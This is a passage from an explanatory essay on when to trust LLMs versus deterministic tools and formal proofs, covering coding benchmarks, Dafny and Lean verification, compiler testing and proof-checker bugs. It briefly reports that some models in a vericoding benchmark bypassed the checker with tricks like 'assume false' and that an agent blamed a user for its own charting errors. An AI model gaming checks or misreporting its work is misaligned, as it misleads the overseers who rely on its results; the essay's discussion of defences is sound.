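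*MirrorCode* gives an idea of the speed. The research group Epoch AI released this benchmark in June 2026 with METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. A model has to rebuild an existing program from scratch. It can run the original freely and read its documentation, but it can't see the source code or use the internet. The task counts as solved only if the new program produces exactly the same output as the original on every test. There are hundreds or thousands of tests, and the model has never seen about a third of them.

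Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology program with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI thinks a human engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks. The model technically failed the task, because its best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks overall, while the leading models of a year earlier would have solved about 30%. No model solved any of the largest tasks, including one that a model worked on for 19 days at a cost of $2,600. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, which would probably score higher.

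Some of the models may have seen the original programs during training, since all but a few are public. Epoch AI checked for this and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorized, and failed on some they seemed to have memorized. Memorization could still explain part of the result.

MirrorCode is good evidence that models are improving quickly at writing programs. It is weaker evidence for letting them do steps that nobody has defined, because Epoch AI gives the model the original program, which it calls a "precise specification". Real work is less precisely specified. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two models at the top of its index of AI capabilities.

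The history of compilers also gives less reason to rely on LLMs than it seems to. Eline (2026) argues in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy* that compilers are reliable partly because of the community around them, in which thousands of people run the same version, report its errors and benefit from the fixes. They can agree on what counts as an error because the language has a definition. LLMs are getting better on average, but a new version may do worse on a prompt that used to work. Even so, Keles, who long held that nobody could build on LLMs because they hallucinate, concedes that hallucination matters less as models improve.

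Better models also make deterministic tools easier to build, as the CertiRocq proof showed. Fast progress in models is therefore not enough to decide whether a model should do the step or write the program that does it.

### How often, and how serious

Brooker, in *It's time to be right*, offers a good way to sort the steps. Brooker works on AI agents at Amazon Web Services and expects their usefulness to depend more on how often they go wrong than on what they can do at their best. The essay places agents on two axes, the frequency of defects and their seriousness, and asks who would use an agent in each position:

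| | Minor defects | Serious defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Rare** | Everybody | Experts who can review and debug the result |
| **Frequent** | People with work where "slop is OK" | Almost nobody |

Brooker's examples of work where slop is OK include one-off scripts, simple user interfaces and a summary of an email about a children's football league. An agent needed five attempts to draw a chart for his essay and kept telling him that the mistake was his, which was annoying but harmless.

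Better models move a step from the bottom row to the top, but not from right to left, because the seriousness of an error depends on what happens to the output, which the shop can change itself. If a model drafts replies for staff to send, a bad draft wastes a minute, whereas the same draft sent automatically could promise a refund that the shop doesn't owe. Pass rates reveal little about severity, since one failed test in 2,001 could be an oddly formatted date or a deleted database. Brooker wants benchmarks to record how severe the failures are.

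The case for the model is therefore strongest where errors do little damage or somebody will quickly notice them. The complaint summaries qualify, as long as staff can see the original message. So does Tomassetti's example of a simple marketing website, which the owner can check by clicking through it in a browser. Some compiler work also qualifies. In many of the studies in *The New Compiler Stack*, an LLM only chooses which of a compiler's existing optimizations to apply. A poor choice may make the program slower, but the compiler still does the translation.

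A learned model suits ambiguous requests when the person who made the request sees the result and can correct it. If a customer asks for "something like the blue one but warmer", a bad suggestion does no harm, and no fixed rule would do better.

Undocumented legacy code is a harder case. Often the people who wrote it have left and the program is the only record of what it should do, so a fixed tool has no specification to work from. A model can explain the code to a maintainer or propose a replacement. If the old program still runs, the team can give both versions the same inputs and compare the results, as MirrorCode does. The comparison only covers the inputs they try, which may be enough for an internal sales report but is much less likely to be enough for payroll.

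The shop's permission check should be deterministic however good the model gets. The rule that customers may open only their own orders fits in a line of code. At the 98.5% accuracy that Zisad measured, a model would make 15,000 wrong decisions in a million requests. Even at 99.99% accuracy, it would make 100, and any of them could open a stranger's account.

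## The case for a model that writes and a checker that decides

A learned model can write the shop's permission check even if it should never make the permission decisions itself. Kleppmann would extend this division of work to most software, as would Leo de Moura, the creator of Lean, in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* In their view, engineers can combine a model's flexibility with a tool's reliability. The model proposes a program, a translation or a proof, which goes into the product only if a small trusted checker accepts it.

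When a sound checker examines a model's output, a higher error rate leads to more attempts rather than more accepted errors. If a team relies on tests that miss 10% of errors, a model that makes twice as many errors sends twice as many to customers. But if a model writes proofs that are wrong 90% of the time and a sound proof checker examines each one, the model needs about ten attempts on average to produce a proof that passes. The extra attempts take time and money, but the checker accepts no wrong proofs.

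### A function that Dafny accepts

Suppose the shop wants to find the largest entry in a list of changes to a customer's balance, where payments are positive and refunds are negative. In Dafny, the specification could look like this:

```
method Largest(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| >= 1
  ensures m in a
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |a| ==> a[k] <= m
```

The `requires` line is a precondition, so the caller must guarantee that the list has at least one entry. The `ensures` lines are postconditions, so the function must guarantee in return that *m* is one of the entries and that no entry is larger than *m*.

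A model might first try this program:

```
{
  m := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < |a|
    invariant 0 <= i <= |a|
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The list could have any length, so Dafny can't check the loop by running it. It needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass. The second invariant above means none of the first *i* entries is larger than *m*. At the start *i* is 0, so there are no entries to consider. Each pass compares one more entry with *m* and keeps the larger value. When the loop ends, *i* equals the length of the list, so no entry in the list is larger than *m*, which is the second postcondition.

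Dafny still rejects the program, because nothing in it implies that *m* is in the list. Given this error, the model adds `invariant m in a`. Dafny then reports that the new invariant may be false when the loop starts, since *m* is 0 and the list may not contain 0. This is a real bug, because the program returns 0 for a customer whose only entries are −5 and −2. Any test with at least one payment in the list would have passed.

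The model then changes the first line to `m := a[0]`. The precondition guarantees that this entry exists, so the new invariant is true at the start. Each pass either leaves *m* unchanged or replaces it with another entry, so the invariant stays true. Both postconditions follow, and Dafny accepts the program.

Dafny can reject a correct program because it can't prove the program correct. It would have done so here if the model had corrected the first line but left out the new invariant.

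### Writing the program and the proof together

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often LLMs succeed at this kind of task. It collects 12,504 specifications from programming exercises, the documentation of mathematical libraries and older benchmarks, with any existing programs and proofs removed. One task is to add two binary numbers. Its specification defines the value of a list of 0s and 1s, and requires the result to be a valid list whose value is the sum of the inputs' values. The model writes the program and the proof. If the checker finds errors, the model sees them and tries again, with five attempts allowed on most tasks.

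LLMs solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust programs) and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus find many proof steps automatically, while in Lean the model has to supply more of them. Adding an English description made no significant difference. On the easier task of getting an existing Dafny program through the verifier, success rose from 68% to 96% in a year.

Most of the tasks involve a single function, so they are much simpler than building a web service. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of the specifications they had translated between languages and found a few with trivial solutions. Sometimes the LLM had dropped a condition in translation, and sometimes the person who wrote the original had left one out.

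Some models got round the checker instead of satisfying it. For example, writing `assume false` in a program makes Dafny assume a contradiction, and because anything follows from a contradiction, every postcondition passes. Bursuc and colleagues therefore search each answer for known tricks like this before accepting it. They also hide any unit tests from the model, which could otherwise write a program that does little more than pass them.

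This search is part of the trusted base, and so is the checker, which is larger in some systems than in others. Lean and Rocq check finished proofs with a small kernel. Dafny and Verus turn the question into logical formulas and rely on the result from a solver, which is a much larger program. Even a small kernel can have bugs, and Lean's has had some.

### A specification with only one answer

The specification of `Largest` allows exactly one answer for each list. If *m*₁ and *m*₂ both satisfy it, each is in the list and at least as large as every entry, so *m*₁ ≤ *m*₂ and *m*₂ ≤ *m*₁, which makes them equal. *Djinnlang* (Henniger, Chong and Amin, 2026) introduces a programming language that requires a proof for every function that its specification allows only one answer for each input. Programmers write only specifications, and an LLM writes the code.

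Let *pre*(*x*) mean that input *x* meets the precondition, and *q*(*x*, *o*) mean that the specification allows output *o* for input *x*. The LLM must prove two things about each specification, in addition to proving that its code satisfies it:

for all *x*, *o*₁, *o*₂: *pre*(*x*) ∧ *q*(*x*, *o*₁) ∧ *q*(*x*, *o*₂) ⟹ *o*₁ = *o*₂

for all *x*: *pre*(*x*) ⟹ there is an *o* with *q*(*x*, *o*)

The first test rules out ambiguity and the second rules out contradictions. The weak specification of absolute value, *y* ≥ 0, fails the first test because it allows both 3 and 7 for the same input. A request to sort orders by price also fails it if two orders can have the same price and the programmer hasn't decided which comes first.

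A conventional program translates the specification into Dafny and leaves gaps for the code and the proofs. The LLM fills the gaps, Dafny checks the result, and the LLM corrects its work until everything passes. Before each check, the system translates the specification again, in case the LLM has altered the Dafny version, and searches for ways to bypass the proofs, such as `assume`. Dafny's ordinary compiler then turns the accepted code into a program that runs without the LLM.

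Comparing LLMs to compilers makes much more sense with Djinnlang than with prompts. Unlike a prompt, a Djinnlang specification determines every output, so programmers should almost never need to read the generated code. But they have to learn a formal language, as *Nondeterminism's not the problem* predicted.

A specification can still be wrong. Henniger and colleagues advise programmers to state the same thing in several ways, so that Dafny can find contradictions. In their specification for printing numbers, each digit is a remainder after division by 10. Typing 100 by mistake would contradict a later line, which requires every character to be at most "9". Failed proofs also exposed four mistakes in a draft specification of Djinnlang's own translator. Repetition is less useful against a misunderstanding, since a programmer who wrongly believes that the return period starts at purchase will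 probably write that every time.

Henniger and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra the same three specifications, 317 lines in total, for a sudoku solver, a data compressor and an interpreter for a small programming language. Both models supplied all 256 required pieces of code and proof. GPT-6 Astra took 33 minutes and cost an estimated $47. Claude took 21 hours and cost $1,026, including $666 spent on making the programs faster.

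The specifications didn't cover speed, and on hard sudokus Claude's final version took 0.13 seconds while GPT-6 Astra's took 47.8. GPT-6 Astra's first compressor crashed on all three test files because it ran out of stack space, a limited area of memory. Dafny had accepted the compressor's proof, but the proof is about a mathematical function and doesn't account for a real machine's memory limits. A team using Djinnlang would still have to test its programs under realistic loads.

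### Checking a faster version against the old one

Sometimes the specification is an existing program that works but is slow. Alive2, a checker for the LLVM compiler framework, compares code before and after an optimization, using a solver to look for an input on which the new version does something the old one didn't allow. This method, called translation validation, works whether a fixed rule or a learned model produced the new version.

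*Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* (Singh, Feng and Saha, 2026) combines an LLM with Alive2. The optimization it studies delays a calculation until the program needs the result. Suppose the shop's service always works out a customer's total spending before calling a function that usually ignores it. Delaying the calculation would often avoid it. But the delay only adds overhead if the function always uses the total, and it could change what the program does if the calculation also changes something else.

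The model was trained on 2,307 functions from eight C projects, using the choices of Wyvern, an existing optimizer with hand-written rules. The model then rewrote functions from LLVM's test suite. Alive2 checked each rewrite, and the model tried again if the check failed.

Singh and colleagues observed no rewrite that changed a program's meaning. But about 76% of the test programs ran slower than they did with Wyvern, and only 9.8% ran as fast or faster. Alive2 can catch rewrites that change a program's meaning, but it doesn't check whether they make the program faster. The comparison is a little unfair to LLMs, because the model was based on Code LLaMA, which is old, and had learned from Wyvern's own choices. Even so, Wyvern is the better choice for an engineer who wants this optimization today.

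Alive2 also checks only a limited number of passes through a loop. If it checks four, it can't find an error that first appears on the fifth. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) notes that Alive2 accepted only 38.2% of the test programs for LLM-Vectorizer, another optimizer that uses an LLM.

Ye and colleagues ask for a full proof instead. An agent receives a function *f* written in Lean and has to produce a faster function *g*, with a proof that:

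for all *x*: *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*)

The agent can replace the whole algorithm. One of the functions finds the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers, originally by trying every combination. The agent's version stores intermediate results in a table and runs more than 4,000 times as fast. An agent can also write a version that is correct only for certain inputs, such as sorted lists, and add a test that sends all other inputs to the old function, so that the combined function still equals *f* on every input.

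Agents found faster, proved versions of 156 of 189 small functions, though the median speed-up was only about 12%. To try larger programs, Ye and colleagues had agents translate 17 applications from C, C++, Go and Rust into Lean. The proved changes sped up 47 of 51 typical uses, and the average gain was again about 12%. These gains are relative to the Lean translations, which may be slower than the originals. Only 15 of the 92 improved functions were faster than their counterparts in the original programs. The team tested the translations but didn't prove them correct, so the proofs don't cover the original applications.

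Proofs are still a big improvement on the usual way of checking such work. Ye and colleagues cite an audit that found correctness failures in 39.5% of the graphics-chip routines that an automated optimization system had accepted.

### One proof for the tool or one for every output

With Alive2 or Djinnlang, every new version of a program needs a new check. CompCert's developers instead proved a property of the compiler itself, so its users never have to deal with a proof. Models can also help with this kind of proof.

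*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes an example from the CertiRocq compiler. One compiler pass names every intermediate result, so that *f*(*g*(*x*)) becomes "let *a* = *g*(*x*), let *b* = *f*(*a*), return *b*". In about four days in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 proved that whenever the original program finishes, the transformed program gives a matching result.

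The earlier human proof, for a similar pass, also covered programs that run forever. Claude recognized that this part of the method doesn't work for the new pass and proved a counterexample, so the new proof covers only programs that finish. This restriction is less serious for CertiRocq, because it compiles Rocq's own language, which normally requires functions to finish. It would be serious for a compiler used on web services, which are supposed to run until someone stops them.

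Once a tool has been proved correct, the proof covers every later use without further proof work, and no build fails for lack of a proof. But nobody knows how to prove an LLM correct in this way. Checking each output avoids this problem because the argument that the output is correct doesn't depend on how the generator works. A team can switch to a new model without invalidating earlier results.

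The disadvantage is that any check can fail, so the team needs a plan for failure. An optimizer can leave the code as it was. In vericoding there may be no older version, and then a team whose model can't find a proof has nothing to ship. Proving the tool correct is therefore worthwhile for a widely shared step such as compiling C, but checking the output makes more sense for the shop's refund code.

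### Proofs about software that already exists

Most existing software wasn't written with proofs in mind. One solution is to rewrite it. For example, an AI agent wrote lean-zip, a new library for DEFLATE, the compression method behind zip files, and proved it correct in Lean. According to de Moura's essay, the library's main theorem is that compressing any data and then decompressing it gives back the original. A program that left the data unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, so the theorem alone doesn't show that the library follows the DEFLATE format. Ye and colleagues point out that specifications are hard to write and that each system needs a new one.

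Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification startup, worked on existing libraries instead (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, Anthropic, 2026). They began with OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source libraries, running them on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. No fuzzer can try every input, because there are more than 10^150,000,000 possible inputs under 64 MB.

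EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes how Anthropic turned each fuzz test into a statement that the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmers wrote into the code). Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq's kernel checked them. Within a few weeks, Claude had proved the statement for 239 entry points (the places where a fuzz test calls into a library) across 123 libraries.

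The proofs come to about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 processor instructions, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Some of the proofs must therefore be about the corrected code, and don't protect anyone still running the old version.

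The guarantee for these 123 libraries covers only the code that the fuzz tests reach, and a library can satisfy it while returning wrong answers. It also assumes a RISC-V processor, a single thread, a fixed amount of memory, and static linking, where the program and its libraries form one file. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with dynamic linking, where the program loads the libraries when it starts. The x86 version of a library consists of different instructions, so the RISC-V proof doesn't apply to it, although many of the bugs that Claude fixed would have affected both versions.

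In the same project, Claude proved the stronger result that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib follows the published standard for the format. The team also had Claude write an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it matches a formal description of the language. To check the description itself, they ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed 99.95% of the time, and the differences were known edge cases.

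A proof about the compiled program also removes the compiler from the trusted base. If a compiler bug had introduced a crash, the proof would fail. A team that proves what it needs about the compiled program therefore doesn't need CompCert, and can use the same method on programs in any language. But even a new version of the compiler may change the instructions, and the team would then have to repair the proof.

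The security firm Zellic is trying to do the same for x86. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof in Lean about a small Linux program, covering its run from the moment the system starts it until it exits. The program uses glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. This makes the proof much harder, because glibc does a lot of work before the program's own code runs and replaces simple routines with versions tuned to the processor. The routine for comparing two pieces of text has 14 instructions in the RISC-V library that Anthropic used, but 316, including 45 jumps, in the glibc version that Zellic had to handle.

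Leip's theorem states that every run that reaches the main part of the program ends in a specified way. It doesn't rule out a crash during start-up, and it assumes one specific processor and that every memory request succeeds. It doesn't cover threads or dynamic linking. Zellic and its partner V12 only began work in mid-September 2026 and published the proof on October 30, so these limits may not last long.

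### What a proof costs now

seL4's developers wrote about 10,000 lines of proof per person per year. At that rate, the 180 million lines for the OSS-Fuzz libraries would have taken 18,000 person-years. This exaggerates the saving, because Claude's proofs are much wordier and only rule out crashes and similar errors. They use about 33 lines for each processor instruction, whereas seL4's use 23 for each line of C, which usually becomes several instructions. But even if only one line in a hundred counted, the work would have taken people 180 years.

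*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* compares Claude's proof for a single program of 18,000 instructions with an older landmark, the machine-checked proof of the four-colour theorem that the mathematician Georges Gonthier completed in 2005. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Gonthier's proof took about 60,000 lines of Rocq, a tenth of what Claude wrote. A proof's length used to be a good measure of the expert labour it required, but now it mostly affects how long the checker takes, since nobody has to read the proof.

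Proving small programs has become cheap enough for an ordinary business. GPT-6 Astra's work on the three Djinnlang programs cost about 15 cents per line of specification. Djinnlang's own translator, with a 4,088-line specification, needed almost 32,000 lines of proof and cost an estimated $1,950. The shop could afford to prove its refund rules at these prices, and to prove them again whenever they change.

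Writing the specification hasn't become easier to the same extent. Tolmach and Klaus think the bottleneck is now writing the specification, choosing assumptions, and deciding what a formal model should include. They discuss an experiment by Boris Cherny, who leads work on the coding agent Claude Code at Anthropic. Cherny asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalize the code of a toolkit for building agents, mostly in Lean, and got 16 proposed changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but it doesn't establish that the toolkit is correct, because the proofs are about a Lean description that Claude wrote, and the real code may behave differently.

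In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is very optimistic about formal verification and believes AI has made it mainstream within a year. But hearing that a system is "formally verified" doesn't make Keles much more confident in it, because people mean so many different things by the phrase. A customer whose supplier makes this claim should ask to see the theorem.

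## How often verified tools and learned models fail

Compilers have some of the best-documented failures because researchers can catch a compiler's mistakes without working out the correct output themselves.

### Testing compilers against each other

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, introduced Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs to find miscompilations. It relies on differential testing, which works like this:

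1. Csmith writes a program that does a lot of arithmetic and then prints a checksum, a number calculated from the program's variables.
2. Several compilers translate the program.
3. A script runs each translation and compares the checksums.
4. If one compiler's checksum differs from the rest, that compiler is probably wrong.

Nobody has to know the correct checksum in advance, but the program must have only one meaning, because two correct compilers can produce different results for a program that adds 1 to the largest integer. The C standard of the time had 191 kinds of undefined behaviour like this, and 52 more cases where the compiler could choose between several results. Csmith analyses each piece of code as it generates it and adds safety checks around risky operations, so that the checksum doesn't depend on any of these behaviours.

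Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others. Some of the bugs were very simple. For example, the version of GCC shipped with one release of Ubuntu Linux miscompiled a comparison of 1 with 255, treating 1 as larger. Turning off optimizations is a common precaution, but 23 of the GCC and LLVM bugs appeared even without them.

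CompCert, the verified compiler, did much better but still had bugs. Six of them silently produced wrong code, all in the front end, which the proof did not cover at the time. Two more came from the formal model of PowerPC assembly language, which left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so CompCert could produce invalid instructions, which the assembler rejected. None of these bugs contradicts CompCert's theorem, which assumes the assembly model is correct. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end. After about six years of processor time, Csmith had found no wrong code in the development version of early 2011. CompCert also had none of the optimizer bugs that turned up in every other compiler tested.

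Yang and colleagues also ran a million random programs through successive releases of GCC and LLVM. GCC 4.5.0 produced wrong code in 0.0054% of tests. LLVM's rate fell from 7.5% in version 2.4 to 0.0002% in version 2.8. These results probably overstate the reliability of the newest releases tested, because their developers had already fixed bugs that Csmith found.

### Asking agents to read the compiler

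LLVM still has plenty of bugs. In *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit*, Lebar (2026), a compiler engineer, describes building a random tester for part of LLVM with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and finding five bugs in a few weeks in January 2026. In May, Lebar had newer models build a similar tester for ptxas, NVIDIA's low-level compiler for graphics chips. In three days it found 40 programs that ptxas miscompiled, and Lebar never looked at the tester's code.

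When the testers began to slow down, Lebar asked Claude to read LLVM's source code, using 50 agents at a time. The agents reported a bug every four minutes in the part that produces code for AMD graphics chips, and almost two a minute in the part for x86 processors. In one afternoon, Lebar spent more than $10,000 and collected hundreds of plausible bugs.

Many of these may not matter. Lebar had reviewed only about 20% of the x86 reports, and some of the agents' reports were wrong. Random testing gives better evidence for each bug, since it produces a program that demonstrably misbehaves. But the agents found at least one serious bug that random testing would probably have missed. LLVM could split an atomic store (a write to memory that other threads must see either completely or not at all) in two, so another thread might read a value that was half old and half new. Lebar thinks such a bug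 could go unnoticed 99% of the time and corrupt data the other 1%.

These results are weak evidence of how often LLVM miscompiles real programs. A compiler can have hundreds of bugs and a tiny failure rate if almost no program triggers them. An engineer choosing a component needs to know that rate, although a low rate doesn't help a customer who triggers a bug.

Searching for bugs also keeps getting cheaper. A few days after publication, Lebar estimated that a newer version of Claude could find each moderately or very serious bug for perhaps a fifth of the cost. Bug counts from 2026 are hard to compare with those from 2011 because people now search with much better tools.

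### Bugs around the proof

Verified systems fail too, mostly where the proved code interacts with anything outside it. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. Each system keeps copies of the same data on several servers. The copies have to stay consistent even when some servers crash or the network delays messages, which is notoriously hard to program correctly.

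Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs:

| Part of the trusted base | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unproved code that connects the system to clients, the network and the disk | 11 | A Verdi server crashed if a client's request arrived in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | An IronFleet tool could report an incorrect program as verified |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |

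One of the connection bugs affected Chapar. Its proved algorithm assumed a reliable network, but the unproved code around it sent updates by a method that can lose or duplicate packets. Suppose a customer of the shop changes a delivery address to Oak Street and then to Elm Street. If a duplicate of the first update arrives after the second update, the server applies it and the parcel goes to Oak Street.

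Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the proved protocols themselves. Mature systems without proofs had many known protocol bugs, so the proofs seem to have worked where they applied. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2017) objected that the comparison should be with systems whose developers put the same resources into other techniques. Jones is right that the study can't show whether proofs are the best use of a developer's time.

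Buyers of a verified system should test the kinds of parts in which Fonseca and colleagues found bugs. These parts typically had only a few hundred lines of code, a tiny fraction of the trusted base. The researchers' tests for them detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

AI agents wrote the compression library lean-zip in Lean and proved it correct. In *who watches the watchers*, kirancodes tested the library and found two bugs, both outside the proved code. One would let an attacker disrupt a service, and no specification had ruled this out. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on.

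### False proofs that Lean accepted

The proof checker can also be wrong. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, which relied on a bug in the kernel.

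de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains what went wrong. Lean users can define data types with parameters, such as a list of integers. When a definition nests one type inside another, the kernel generates an auxiliary type. Parameters that played no part in the stored data disappeared during this step, so the kernel never checked them. Someone could put a meaningless expression there and use it to prove a contradiction, from which anything follows. The faulty part of the trusted base was therefore the kernel's code. Lean's underlying logic was fine. The developers proposed a fix within an hour of receiving a bug report on July 28.

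Engineers worried about the kernel can run a second checker. The main one, nanoda, is a separate program in a different language, but a week-old version also accepted the false disproof because of an unrelated bug that its developers had just fixed. In the place that Lean's kernel skipped, the disproof used an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because it copied that part of the design. Two checkers are much less useful if they share mistakes, or if an attacker can look for a mistake in each.

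Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that second checkers are worth the trouble. Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, knew of no case where a second checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI model specialized in cybersecurity had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda, a second checker for Lean, caught all of them. This partly answers Paulson, although nanoda caught them in test cases from a deliberate search, not in proofs that anyone was relying on. Lean's release notes describe another false proof since then that both the kernel and nanoda accepted.

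AI has made such bugs easier to find. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin found a different kernel bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol a week before the Collatz one became known. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) reports that adversarial testing with AI had exposed three more by September. A false proof can also appear to pass without a kernel bug. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a nonsensical proof that Lean appeared to accept because of a fault in a function that cuts up text.

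An engineer writing an ordinary proof was very unlikely to hit the Collatz bug, because Lean's usual front end rejects the bad expression and exploiting the bug required sending a definition straight to the kernel. A bigger worry is a model that keeps trying until a checker accepts its work. Models in the vericoding experiments had already used tricks such as assuming a contradiction, and a strong model could find a kernel bug in the same way.

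Lean's developers have responded with more checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one called con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision, meaning that it cannot accept a proof of a contradiction if standard set theory is free of contradictions. The consistency proof rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz disproof. Bugs in Lean's compiler or runtime could still make con-leche give wrong results, so the developers also ship con-ron, a Rust version with a proof that it follows the same algorithm. A false proof would probably get past both checkers only if each had a different bug that let it through.

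### Models doing the compiler's job

Experiments from 2025 give much higher failure rates for models that translate code directly. The models are now old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest:

| Study | Task | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 20 small C programs to assembly | 28% to 35%, depending on the processor |
| Fang and colleagues | 151 programs with complicated loops, from a compiler's internal language to assembly | 46% |
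| Heakl and colleagues | 164 short programs, from x86 to ARM assembly | 99% without optimization, 45% with it |
| Heakl and colleagues | 65 larger programs, from x86 to ARM assembly | 49% without optimization, 15% with it |

Zhang and colleagues also sorted about 18,000 errors from four models. The assembler reported 88% of them, such as invalid instructions, and only 622 were wrong results from a program that ran. One bad translation can cause many error messages, so wrong results made up a larger share of the bad translations than of the errors. Still, most of the failures were obvious, while a compiler bug that silently changes a total is rarer but harder to notice.

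In *QiMeng-NeuComBack*, Fang, Wen and colleagues (2025) gave each model one attempt at a translation and up to two chances to correct it. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 69 of the 151 programs and GPT-4o on 3. Fang and colleagues then had DeepSeek-R1 write itself better instructions based on its earlier mistakes. On 25 programs not used in that step, its successes rose from 11 to 16. After further optimization, 14 of those 16 ran faster than the output of Clang, LLVM's C compiler, at a high optimization setting. Models may therefore be useful for finding faster code, as long as something else checks the result.

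The best scores came from a small model trained specifically for the job. In *Guaranteed Guess*, Heakl, Hashmi and colleagues (2025) trained it on 1.3 million programs they had compiled for different processors. It translated all but one of the short, unoptimized programs correctly, but did far worse on optimized code, where the compiler has rearranged the instructions, and on larger programs, many of which were too long for the model. The "guarantee" in the title refers to unit tests, which ran about 98% of the lines. Code that passes these tests can still fail on values they didn't cover.

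A current model would probably do much better on all of these tasks. But in the most impressive experiment with models and compilation as of early 2026, the models wrote a compiler rather than compiling code themselves.

### A compiler that models wrote

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in Rust for Anthropic, over nearly 2,000 sessions and at a cost of $20,000. The compiler could compile Linux, the database PostgreSQL and the game Doom, and it passed 99% of most compiler test suites, including a demanding one from GCC.

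The agents used differential testing themselves. When they first tried to compile Linux, they all got stuck on the same bug, so Carlini had GCC compile most of the files and Claude's compiler the rest. If the resulting system failed, the fault was in the files that Claude's compiler had compiled, and different agents could look for faults in different files.

Carlini reports that the compiler relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, and that its own assembler and linker were still buggy. The code it produced ran slower than code from GCC with all optimizations turned off. Towards the end of development, new features and fixes often broke something that had worked before.

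Tests with Csmith soon showed a much higher failure rate than the test suites had. Regehr (2026), whose research group created Csmith, discusses a public bug report in which the compiler miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 programs from YARPGen, another random generator from the same group. YARPGen works out in advance what its program should print, so it doesn't need a second compiler for comparison. A compiler can evidently pass 99% of a standard test suite and still miscompile one random program in seven. Yang and colleagues had warned in 2011 that fixed test suites are not enough.

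Regehr then ran YARPGen repeatedly, reduced each failing program to a few lines, and asked Codex to fix the bug. After 11 fixes, an overnight run of about 200,000 YARPGen programs produced no miscompilations. Regehr then tried about 200,000 Csmith programs, which produced none either. The Csmith result is more convincing because Regehr hadn't used Csmith to find the bugs.

Most of the bugs were basic misunderstandings of C. For example, converting −8 to an unsigned 32-bit number in C should give 4,294,967,288, but the compiler sometimes left it as −8. Regehr thinks a serious compiler would not contain mistakes like this, and he expects this one to have more of them in parts of the language that the two generators don't cover. He had expected clumsy patches from Codex, but its fixes impressed him.

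Csmith provides the closest thing to a direct comparison between these compilers:

| Compiler | Wrong code in Csmith tests |
|---|---|
| LLVM 2.4 | 7.5% |
| LLVM 2.8 | 0.0002% |
| GCC 4.5.0 | 0.0054% |
| CompCert, development version of early 2011 | None in six years of processor time |
| Claude's compiler, before the fixes | 14 of 101 |
| Claude's compiler, after 11 fixes | None in about 200,000 |

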